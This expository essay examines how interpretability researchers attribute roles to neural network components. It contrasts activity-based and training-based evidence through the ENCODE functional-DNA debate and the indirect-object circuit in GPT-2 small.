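# Activity-based and constraint-based evidence for the role of a neural network component

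## What the question is and where the two kinds of evidence come from

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the parts of a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. They often describe a part by its job, saying for example that a neuron detects curves in images, that an attention head copies an earlier word, or that a group of heads moves a name from one place in a sentence to another. Two kinds of evidence can support such a description. Activity-based evidence shows that the part responds to something, computes something or changes something later in the network. Constraint-based evidence shows that training formed the part, or keeps it, because of what it does. For instance, the network's errors may increase when somebody alters the part, or the same part may appear in networks that different people trained separately. The two kinds of evidence often agree,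 but when they disagree, it is unclear whether the part has the job at all. Biologists have had a similar argument about human DNA since 2012.

A language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. It computes these probabilities from logits, one raw score per possible token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned during training. After training, the weights stay fixed, while its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, vary with that input.

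A component is any part of a trained network that someone might assign a role: a neuron, a weight, an attention head (a unit that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one), a feature or a circuit. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activations that researchers take to represent one property, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers credit with one behaviour. A component's role is what it does for the network, as opposed to any effect it happens to have, and most of the difficulty is in distinguishing the two.

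Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, or training error. On a single token, a language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Engineers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Researchers can compare these to see when a component appeared and whether it lasted.

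Much of the evidence comes from interventions. In ablation, a researcher removes a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as its average, and observes what changes. In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a model completes a sentence about Paris with "France". If patching in a component's activation from a sentence about Rome changes the answer to "Italy", that component carried information about the city.

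The statement "this head copies the earlier name" could mean several things. It could mean that the head performs an operation, raising the probability of a name that has occurred earlier in the text. It could also mean that the model's performance depends on this operation, so that the model would predict text less well if the head stopped copying. Or it could mean that training built or preserved the head because it copies.

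One of these claims can be true of a component while another is false. A head may copy names mostly in places where copying makes the prediction worse. A component may be indispensable now only because other components developed around it, and not because training ever favoured what it does. A component may also form during training because it serves some purpose, then remain without contributing anything after a better mechanism for that purpose develops. The verb "copies" fits all of these cases, so readers can't tell from the verb alone which claim a writer is making.

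### Two components with equal effects

A small calculation shows how much a component's operation can differ from its contribution. Suppose a model's vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and two contexts occur equally often. The next token is always A in the first context and always B in the second. Without any added component, the model gives A a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. We then add one of two components, P or Q. P adds 1 to A's logit in both contexts, while Q adds 1 in the first and subtracts 1 in the second.

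Because the two tokens start with equal logits, adding 1 to A's logit raises A's probability to e/(e + 1) = 0.731, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 1/(e + 1) = 0.269. A common measure of how far a component moves a model's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p/q), where p is the token's probability with the component in place and q its probability without. For P, in either context, that gives

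0.731 × ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.278 − 0.167 = 0.111 nats.

For Q the sum is the same in the first context, and in the second the two terms merely change places. So P and Q move the output by exactly the same amount. (The KL divergence is not symmetric. With p and q exchanged it comes to 0.120 nats, again for both components.)

The loss separates them at once:

| Component present | Loss in the first context (A is right) | Loss in the second context (B is right) | Mean loss | Change in mean loss |
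|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −ln 0.5 = 0.693 | −ln 0.5 = 0.693 | 0.693 | |
| P | −ln 0.731 = 0.313 | −ln 0.269 = 1.313 | 0.813 | +0.120 |
| Q | −ln 0.731 = 0.313 | −ln 0.731 = 0.313 | 0.313 | −0.380 |

P lowers the loss by 0.380 nats where A is right and raises it by 0.620 where A is wrong, so it does net harm over the two contexts. Q lowers the loss by 0.380 in both. A component's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's outputs, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when a researcher ablates it, which is negative if the component does harm. P and Q both have an effectiveness of 0.111 nats, but P's helpfulness is −0.120 and Q's is 0.380.

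Training would also affect the two components differently. If each component's output is multiplied by an adjustable strength, currently 1, the slope of the mean loss with respect to that strength is +0.231 for P and −0.269 for Q. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so it would weaken P until it disappeared and would strengthen Q. In a real network, P might still survive because training stopped too soon or because the weights that produce P do something useful elsewhere. One suspected case is the interference weight, a connection that exists only because the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A researcher who found P in such a network could truthfully report that P promotes token A, but whether that is P's role depends on how one defines a role.

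### Causal roles and selected effects

Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of what it is for a part to have a function. One is the causal-role account, whose classic version Robert Cummins published in 1975. On his view, we ask for a part's function to learn how a larger system does something. We pick a capacity of the system and analyse it into simpler capacities of the parts. A part's function is whatever it contributes to the system's capacity, regardless of the part's history. The heart's function is to pump, because pumping is what the heart contributes to the body's capacity to circulate blood. A heart that formed by chance this morning would have the same function if it pumped.

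In 1973 Larry Wright argued that a function must explain why the thing that has it is there. The function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan in 1984 and Karen Neander in 1991 interpreted this "because" in terms of a history of selection. For Millikan, an item's proper function is whatever earlier items of its kind did that helps to explain why they were copied. For Neander, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The usual name for this family of views is selected-effect function, which means the effect for which selection favoured a part and which explains why the part is there.

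The heart's sound is the stock example of the difference between the selected-effect and causal-role accounts of function. The thumping of a beating heart is very useful in diagnosis, but as Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) note in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, it is not the evolutionary reason that we have hearts. Selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped well, and the noise was a by-product of the pumping, so on the selected-effect account it has no function. The causal-role account is less clear-cut. The noise contributes nothing to circulation, but it does contribute to a body's capacity to reveal its condition to a doctor with a stethoscope, and the definition alone does not rule out choosing that capacity for analysis. Defenders of causal roles know of this problem and, according to Doolittle and colleagues, have tended to rely on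 the good sense of working biologists to pick systems and capacities worth analysing.

Doolittle and colleagues hold that selected-effect functions are a subset of causal roles, since selection cannot favour a part, or go on favouring it, unless the part contributes something to the system around it. But not every causal role is a selected-effect function. They list three ways a trait can have important effects that selection on organisms never shaped. The effect may be a by-product of another structure that selection did shape, as the heart's noise is. It may result from selection at another level. For example, a virus that lies dormant in a bacterium's DNA and later multiplies does so to its own advantage, and nobody would call this the bacterium's function. Or the trait may have arisen through neutral processes, without any selection for it.

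Doolittle and colleagues' example of a neutral process bears on the difference between needing a part and having it for a reason. Introns are stretches within a gene that a cell must cut out of the gene's RNA copy before using that copy. Some introns could once cut themselves out. Proteins that happened to associate with them then masked mutations that would otherwise have damaged this ability, and as the mutations accumulated, the introns came to depend on the proteins. A cell that lost those proteins today would suffer badly, but the dependence arose by accident, not because natural selection favored it as an improvement. Selection now preserves the arrangement, and they remark that nobody has seriously addressed whether such an effect should count as a selected one. An ablation experiment on such a system would show only that the part matters now.

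The lowest category in their scheme is what they call "mere effects". Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences, so any stretch of DNA containing such a sequence can be cut by that enzyme. This is very convenient for molecular biologists but does nothing for the organism. They objected that a large and prominent research project had counted effects of this kind as functions.

### The dispute over functional DNA

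The human genome has about three billion bases, the letters of DNA, and only about 1.5 percent of them code for proteins. Since the early 1970s, many biologists have thought that most of the rest is "junk", sequence that mutates freely because nothing depends on it. One reason is that genome size bears little relation to an organism's apparent complexity, a puzzle called the C-value paradox. Another is that people acquire too many new mutations in each generation for natural selection to maintain the whole sequence. An early calculation put the limit at about a fifth of the genome.

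The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) is a large public project begun in 2003 to list every functional element in the human genome. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the ENCODE Project Consortium reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80 percent of the genome. It defined a functional element as a discrete segment of the genome that either encodes a product, such as a protein, or displays "a reproducible biochemical signature". Across 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types, 80.4 percent of the genome took part in at least one recorded biochemical event in at least one cell type.

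The recorded events differ greatly in how much of the genome they cover:

| What the assays registered | What a positive result means | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| RNA | The cell copies this stretch of DNA into RNA | 62% |
| Histone modifications | The proteins around which this DNA winds carry certain chemical marks | 56.1% |
| Open chromatin | The DNA is loosely packed, so that an enzyme can reach and cut it | 15.2% |
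| Transcription-factor binding | A protein of the kind that regulates genes sits somewhere in this region | 8.1% |
| Binding motif or footprint (the strictest measure) | The exact short sequence where such a protein makes contact | 8.5% |
| Any of the consortium's elements | At least one event in at least one type of cell | 80.4% |

The classes overlap, so their shares do not add up to the total. Without the RNA and the broad histone marks, coverage falls to 44.2 percent. The strictest measure, 8.5 percent, is only about twice the share of the genome that the consortium considered to be under constraint across mammals. Most of the gap between 8.5 and 80.4 percent comes from the assays that are least informative about what a given base contributes. All the assays in the table provide activity-based evidence, because they record that something happens at a place in the genome.

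The consortium also used constraint-based evidence. Its paper cites comparisons between species which suggest that selection preserves 3 to 8 percent of bases. The consortium also made a well-designed comparison between the sites where each regulatory protein binds and sites that have an equally suitable sequence but show no sign of binding. In every case the bound sites varied less, both between mammalian species and among living people, so binding is some evidence of selection. But depending on the cell type and assay, between 17 and 90 percent of the regulatory regions showed no sign of constraint across mammals. The consortium expected that some of these matter only in primates or in humans and that the rest are neutral, meaning that they are active in the cell and perhaps have visible effects, but do not affect survival or reproduction. It still included them in the 80 percent.

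Evolutionary biologists soon objected to the claim that more than 80 percent of the genome is functional. Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, cited estimates that purifying selection, the removal of harmful mutations, conserves less than 10 percent of the genome. If both figures were right, they argued, at least 70 percent of the genome would be functional sequence that no mutation could ever damage. Anything that works can break, so sequence that mutations cannot damage probably has no function. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, a later paper from the same group, uses a traffic accident to argue that not every activity is a function. If every activity were, the hood of a car that strikes a pedestrian would have the function of harming the pedestrian, and the pedestrian would have the function of denting the hood.

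Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, made another argument against the definition. He asked what the consortium's methods would find in a genome far larger than ours, such as that of a lungfish. If the number of functional elements stayed about the same, it would be sensible to regard the rest of the larger genome as junk, or at least to give it a structural role that does not depend on its sequence. If the number rose with the size of the genome, then either lungfish are much more complicated than people, or larger genomes spread the same work over more sequence, or the definition includes many sites that biologists would not ordinarily call functional. The argument is effective because it requires no theory of function, only a test of whether the number of elements depends on anything besides the amount of DNA.

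Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, proposed a more direct control in the same year. He suggested putting a few million bases of random synthetic DNA into a human cell and running the ENCODE assays on it. He expected the cell to transcribe some of it, regulatory proteins to bind to it and its histones to acquire marks, all reproducibly. Because the random sequence could not have a selected function, its activity would show the level to expect from noise.

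In 2024 Brendan Camellato, Jef Boeke and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They synthesised a human gene and its surroundings, about 100,000 bases, in reverse order, which keeps the general composition of the DNA but destroys its evolved signals. In yeast, both the reversed sequence and the ordinary human version were widely active, although neither had evolved to work there. In mouse embryonic stem cells, the reversed sequence was silent and the cells covered it with repressive marks. Eddy's expectation therefore held in yeast and failed in the mammalian cells, at least for this sequence and this type of cell. The mouse result gives ENCODE some support, since it suggests that mammalian cells do not transcribe whatever DNA they contain, but it does not justify the 80 percent figure. Nearly half of the human genome consists of recognisable repeats, many of them remains of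 transposable elements (sequences that copy themselves around the genome). Regulatory proteins can bind to parts of these repeats and cells can transcribe them, so a sequence may be more active than a scrambled one because it came from a transposable element, even if its activity is of no use to the organism.

The share of the genome under constraint is uncertain, though much less so than the dispute might suggest. Researchers usually estimate it by aligning the genomes of many species and looking for stretches that have changed less than neutral sequence would. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) gives a range of 3 to 15 percent for such studies. The higher figures come from methods that allow for constrained sequences that evolve quickly. Chris Rands and colleagues in 2014, and the Zoonomia project in a much larger comparison of mammals in 2023, both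 estimated about 11 percent or less. In line with such estimates, Doolittle and Brunet wrote in *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) that perhaps 90 percent of our DNA is biochemically active but does not contribute to fitness in any way that depends on its sequence.

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, questioned the use of conservation as the test of function. They pointed out that conservation is measured relative to a neutral sequence, and that researchers often use old transposable elements for this comparison, assuming that they do nothing. If many of them do something, the method undercounts functional sequence. This objection is fair but limited, because researchers also use standards that don't rest on that assumption, such as positions within genes where any of the four bases yields the same protein. Mattick and Dinger also argued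 that regulatory sequences can change a great deal and still work, which is harder to dismiss.

The consortium's own members conceded some points. In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) wrote that there is no universal definition of function and distinguished three approaches to it. The biochemical approach records molecular activity, the evolutionary approach measures constraint, and the genetic approach alters a sequence and looks for a consequence in the cell or the organism. They acknowledged the weakness of biochemical evidence, since a signature may be a result of function rather than a cause of it, or may occur at random. For example, the protein GATA1 is essential at some of the sites it occupies in the precursors of red blood cells, but it also occupies many others where it has no detectable effect. About 75 percent of the genome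 produces some kind of RNA, but for the class of RNA whose abundance they could estimate, 70 percent of the coverage came from sequences present at less than about one copy per cell. They thought it would be surprising if none of this were noise, because machinery that never made a stray transcript would be a heavy burden on a cell.

In their review, the other approaches do only somewhat better. Constraint can go undetected where sequences are hard to align, and comparison between species misses nearly everything specific to humans. It also reveals little about what a conserved sequence does. Genetic tests, which many biologists regard as the gold standard, miss effects that are small or appear only in rare circumstances, and a second element may compensate for the one removed. Researchers have deleted large, highly conserved stretches of DNA from mice and found no visible defect. Kellis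 and colleagues conclude that a lack of conservation is not evidence that a sequence has no function, and that the three approaches have to be used together.

Three regulatory sequences near the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, illustrate why. The different kinds of evidence agree on the first, which binds regulatory proteins, boosts the output of nearby genes, and has binding sites that are conserved across mammals. The second also binds proteins and boosts a gene's output in tests, but it shows almost no conservation, so a researcher who relied on conservation would have rejected it. The third, which lies between a fetal and an adult haemoglobin gene, doesn't boost output in the standard test and shows almost no conservation either, but it helps switch off the fetal genes in adults. Only primates silence these genes at that stage of life, which at least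 partly explains why a comparison across all mammals finds so little conservation.

Doolittle and colleagues described the limits of this compromise in a note added to their paper as it went to press. In their view, Kellis and colleagues had discussed the strengths of three kinds of evidence without saying what the evidence was for. This seems right, and it is the point that carries over best to other fields. The three methods can supplement each other only if they measure the same thing. If "function" means a selected effect, a biochemical signature is weak evidence of it and conservation is strong evidence, but if it means a causal role, the order may well be reversed. Combining the methods without choosing a meaning produces a list of sequences that are of interest for different reasons.

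Other philosophers defended ENCODE by making the opposite choice. Pierre-Luc Germain, Emanuele Ratti and Federico Boem argued in 2014 that selected effects presuppose causal roles, because selection can only act on something that a part already does. On their view, selection is a convenient proxy for the roles that matter, but it may be a poor one for medicine. A sequence that promotes a disease of old age matters to a physician even if it never affected reproduction. They therefore read the 80 percent as the share of the genome that engages in relevant biochemical activity and very probably has a causal role in something biomedical researchers care about.

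The argument about medicine is sound, but the words "very probably" are harder to accept. On Cummins's account, a causal role is a contribution to some capacity, and detecting that a protein binds does not show that the binding contributes to anything. GATA1's many idle binding sites are a counterexample from ENCODE's own field. So even a reader who takes the causal-role side has reason to regard the 80 percent as a list of candidates, which is roughly how ENCODE has since described its results. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) counts an element that does not specify a product as functional only if its activity has a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) calls the nearly one million regulatory elements that the project had by then mapped in humans "candidate" elements, which may serve functional roles.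 The dispute continues, and *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) still treats junk as the null hypothesis, so whoever asserts a function has to demonstrate it.

### From genomes to networks

Few interpretability researchers say which account of function they hold. The comparison with genomics is an analogy, but a fairly close one. Recording which inputs excite a neuron resembles a biochemical survey and has the same weakness, since a neuron can respond to something even if the rest of the network doesn't use the response. Ablation and patching resemble the geneticist's deletions and substitutions, and redundancy complicates them too, because other attention heads sometimes compensate when a researcher removes one. The counterpart of conservation is less obvious, because a single network has no relatives to align it with. Researchers can instead look at whether the loss rises when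 a component changes, whether the component persists across checkpoints, whether the model reuses it in several tasks, and whether it recurs in models trained from different starting points.

Researchers who study neural networks are in some respects much better placed than evolutionary biologists, who have to infer past selection from the sequences that survive. A network's history is available in its checkpoints, and anyone with the data can compute the loss that training reduced. Eddy's control is also easy to apply, because a researcher can run the same tests in an afternoon on an untrained network with random weights. This network is a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed role cannot exist. The analogy with evolution is weakest on the point that matters most to Millikan and Neander. A network under training does not leave varying descendants as organisms do, so it takes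 a separate argument to show that training selects anything in their sense.

A single ablation can supply either kind of evidence, a complication that genomics does not have in quite this form. The change in the outputs is evidence about what the component does, while the change in the loss is evidence about whether training would keep it, provided the loss is measured on text like the training data. If a researcher ablates P and measures the loss only in the first context, where A is always right, the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.693 nats. By that test, the increase of 0.380 makes P look exactly as helpful as Q. Interpretability experiments very often use a narrow set of prompts on which the behaviour of interest is correct. On such prompts, a component that raises the loss over the training data as a whole can look like one that training would keep.

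## The case for activity: a component's role is what it does

On the activity view, a component's role is the operation it performs in the trained network, whatever led training to produce it. This view is close to Cummins's causal-role account, with the model's performance on some task as the capacity to be explained. Most roles that interpretability researchers publish rest on it implicitly, because the evidence for them comes from measuring and altering activations in a trained network. That evidence ranges from lists of inputs that activate a neuron to experiments that swap activations between two runs and test a prediction about the result.

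### From responses to interventions

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide descriptions of a component into those that give the causes of its activation and those that give the consequences, and they prefer descriptions that give both. Neuroscientists have terms for the same division. A cell's receptive field is the input it is sensitive to, and its projective field is its effect on what comes after it.

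Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to artificial networks in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They define a unit's contribution to an output as the combination of its receptive and projective fields, and note that its activation reflects only the receptive field. One simple measure of contribution multiplies the unit's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. By this measure, two units with the same activation can contribute differently. Suppose two units in an image classifier both have an activation of 3. If the "panda" score falls by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in the first unit's activation, that unit contributes 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. The second unit contributes 0 if the score doesn't depend on it.

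The simplest way to describe a receptive field is to run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate a component most. A person looks for what the inputs have in common and writes a label, such as "text in French". Language models now write many of these labels. To grade a label, researchers check how well a person or a model can use it to predict the component's activation on new inputs. A high grade shows that the label describes the component's responses, but not that the rest of the network uses them. These labels can also misdescribe the responses. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

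A probe starts from the concept instead. The researcher labels inputs by hand, for instance by whether the subject is singular or plural, and trains a small classifier to recover the label from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry that information. The network may still not use it, because a probe can succeed on activations that do not affect the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

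A researcher can multiply a component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. The result shows which tokens the component directly makes more or less likely, but it doesn't include any effects the component has through later components.

Ablation and patching capture both kinds of effect, but patching only reveals what differs between the two inputs. For example, patching between sentences about Paris and Rome can show where the model holds information about the city, but not what makes it answer with a country, since both sentences call for one. Path patching is a finer version that changes only what one component passes to another specific component.

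Melander and colleagues used ablation to check whether contributions are a better guide than activations. They studied ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, whose channels are groups of units that respond to the same pattern across an image. They measured each channel's contributions on 50,000 images and looked for sets of channels that contribute together. When they removed about 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the sets most closely associated with black widow spiders, the network largely lost its ability to recognise black widows but did about as well as before on other classes. Across the 1,000 classes, sets chosen by contribution allowed such targeted removal more reliably than sets chosen by activation.

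An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim, that a component holds the value of a particular variable in an algorithm the network might be running. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network normally outputs 6. If the researcher repeats that run but replaces those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5 and 9, the proposal predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. A rival proposal, that the neurons hold the sum of the last two numbers, predicts 1 + 14 = 15. The swap can distinguish these proposals, whereas ordinary testing cannot, because both algorithms give the correct total when nobody intervenes.

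*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory behind such tests. An alignment matches each variable in the algorithm to a group of quantities in the network, with a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. It may leave out some parts of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how closely the two agree over many swaps.

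### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made one of the most detailed attempts yet to assign roles to the parts of a language model. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their prompts were unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. A simple algorithm can find it by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

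They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, with names drawn from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John (e to the power 3.56). The right name had the higher logit on 99.3 percent of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since a model can give Mary a higher probability than John and still give some other word the highest.

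Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over a set of altered sentences. These used the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and no answer was right. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar of the sentence.

Their path patching takes four runs of the model. The first two record every head's activation on the original sentence and on the altered one. The third uses the original sentence, with one head set to its value from the altered sentence and all other heads held at their original values, and records what reaches a chosen receiver. In the fourth, the receiver gets this recorded value and everything after it proceeds normally. The resulting change in the logit difference measures the head's influence on that receiver, excluding any influence that passes through other heads between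 them.

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. With the final logits as the receiver, only a few heads had much effect. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) greatly reduced the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads attended mostly to Mary, meaning they drew most of their information from that token, with an average attention weight of 0.59. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated from their weights what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the five tokens it promoted most in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three heads the Name Mover Heads.

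Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to Mary instead of John. A head sets its attention by comparing a query from its current position with keys from earlier positions. Using path patching to the Name Movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which mostly attend to the second John. When they patched all four, the Name Movers attended more to the first John and less to Mary. They named these four heads S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

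They then tested what these heads transmit by patching in their outputs from sentences with different names or a different order of names. The heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now ranked John above Mary by almost as much as it had ranked Mary above John. Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99, and reversing only the name signal gave 1.77. The position of the repeated name therefore affects the output more than its identity does, which would be hard to guess from the simple algorithm.

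Another round of path patching led to the heads that detect the repetition in the first place. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Operation assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second John, attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, on the word after the first John, that John came before it |
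| Induction | 4 | At the second John, find the word that followed the first, and signal the repetition by this route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, take up these signals and steer the Name Movers away from John |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy names to the output when the Name Movers are missing |

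The evidence is uneven across the classes of attention head. For the Name Movers, it covers what they attend to, what they write and what happens when their output changes. For the Duplicate Token Heads, Wang and colleagues confirmed on random sequences that the heads attend to earlier copies of a token, but ran out of time for planned checks of how the heads' weights produce this behavior. They did not intervene on the model's other main components, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. The model cannot do the task without those layers, and the circuit does not explain what they contribute.

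Descriptions of a component's role also lose precision when they are repeated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of this circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. The description credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. It also says that the S-Inhibition Heads suppress the logit of the repeated name, whereas the patching experiments show that they work by redirecting the attention of other heads. A model that has read about a circuit can describe it plausibly without testing anything, so labels written by models need experimental checks as much as labels written by people.

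### Testing the whole circuit

To test the explanation as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit and measured the logit difference again. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit alone. They proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit by itself achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.
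- Completeness: the circuit and the model should still behave alike after the same heads are missing from both. If K is any set of heads in the circuit, the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head as well makes a noticeable difference.

Completeness matters because a model might have two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would leave out the other. Removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model would reveal the omission, because the circuit would fail while the model would still perform the task.

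The circuit passed the minimality test, though for some heads the effect was as small as 1 percent of the original logit difference. Its results on completeness were mixed. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes, from both the circuit and the model, the two kept similar logit differences. But when they searched one head at a time for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the two up to 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. Something in the model besides the 26 heads therefore helps with the task.

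Faithfulness by itself proves little, as results from a smaller circuit show. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit that left out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and a few less clear-cut heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head version's, but it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. Sharkey and colleagues, citing later work, warn that measured faithfulness depends on exactly how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, and that a circuit can match the model on average but match it poorly on individual prompts.

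Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself raise the error rate. They acknowledged that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. Still, a prediction about inputs unlike those used to find the circuit supports the proposed roles better than the faithfulness score does.

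Wang and colleagues used training only to explain roles that were puzzling. They speculated that the Negative Name Movers might hedge the model's predictions and so avoid a high loss when it is wrong, and that the Backup Name Movers might exist because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network. They tested neither idea. They had already named both classes for what the heads do, so the names would still apply if both guesses were wrong.

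### What speaks for the view

The strongest argument for the activity view is that anyone can check its claims. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers can measure and manipulate the parts of a neural network with perfect precision, which is impossible with brains, economies or the weather. A sceptic who doubts that a head copies names can load the same weights, run the same patch and get the same numbers. A claim about why training produced the head is much harder to check, especially for the many models released without checkpoints or training data.

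Intervention also shows dependence directly, so a researcher doesn't have to infer it from a correlation or from a component's persistence through training. If changing only one head's output makes the model rank John above Mary, then the model's original ranking on that input depended on that head. An intervention therefore tests for the contribution that the causal-role account requires, which ENCODE's biochemical surveys did not do.

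Another argument is that a component's history cannot improve predictions about a network whose weights are fixed. Two networks with identical weights give identical outputs on every input and after every intervention, even if one was trained and the other's weights were drawn at random. Researchers sometimes build networks by hand or compile simple programs into weights to test interpretability methods on cases where they know the right answer. It would be odd to deny that a component in such a network has a role just because no training took place. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced the curve detectors of an image classifier with simple parts they had made themselves, which let them check their account of the originals because that account specified an operation. The argument applies only while the weights stay fixed, so it does not cover what a component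 will do if somebody trains the network further.

Finally, engineers assign roles by what components do because this suits their purposes. Someone who wants to stop a classifier from recognising black widows needs to know which channels to remove, but not how those channels arose. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. The record by that standard is modest so far, since they report that interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in fair comparisons with other methods on realistic tasks.

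Defining a component's role by what it does still requires deciding which effects count. The two Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the correct name in a task where the model should produce that name. If the capacity being explained is naming the right person, they do not contribute to it, so on Cummins's account they would have no role in it. If the capacity is assigning suitable probabilities to words in general, they may well have a role, but Wang and colleagues' prompts cannot show this because copying the remaining name is always correct in them. The name "Negative Name Mover" accurately describes an effect, but that effect may or may not be a role.

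### Causes that a single ablation misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that most causal methods in interpretability rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973 and which philosophers have long known to have problems. In its simplest version, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the usual counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either rock had been missing, the other would still have broken the bottle, so by this test neither rock caused it to break.

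Suppose that two neurons in a network each send a signal of 1 to a third, which adds its inputs but cannot rise above 1. Ablating either one leaves the third at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. A researcher who removes components one at a time would conclude that neither plays any part. Mueller calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from preemption, in which one cause is at work and another would take over if the first failed.

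The Backup Name Movers are a case of preemption. Wang and colleagues found them only after removing all three Name Movers at once, which to their surprise lowered the logit difference by just 5 percent. That small drop understates what the Name Movers contribute when the model runs normally, because the backups compensated for their removal. Path patching measures that contribution by holding all the other heads at their original values, so that the backups cannot compensate.

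Mueller's other concern is that dependence is not always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved. Similarly, an early component may be essential to a later one that matters, yet ablating the early component may have little effect on the output.

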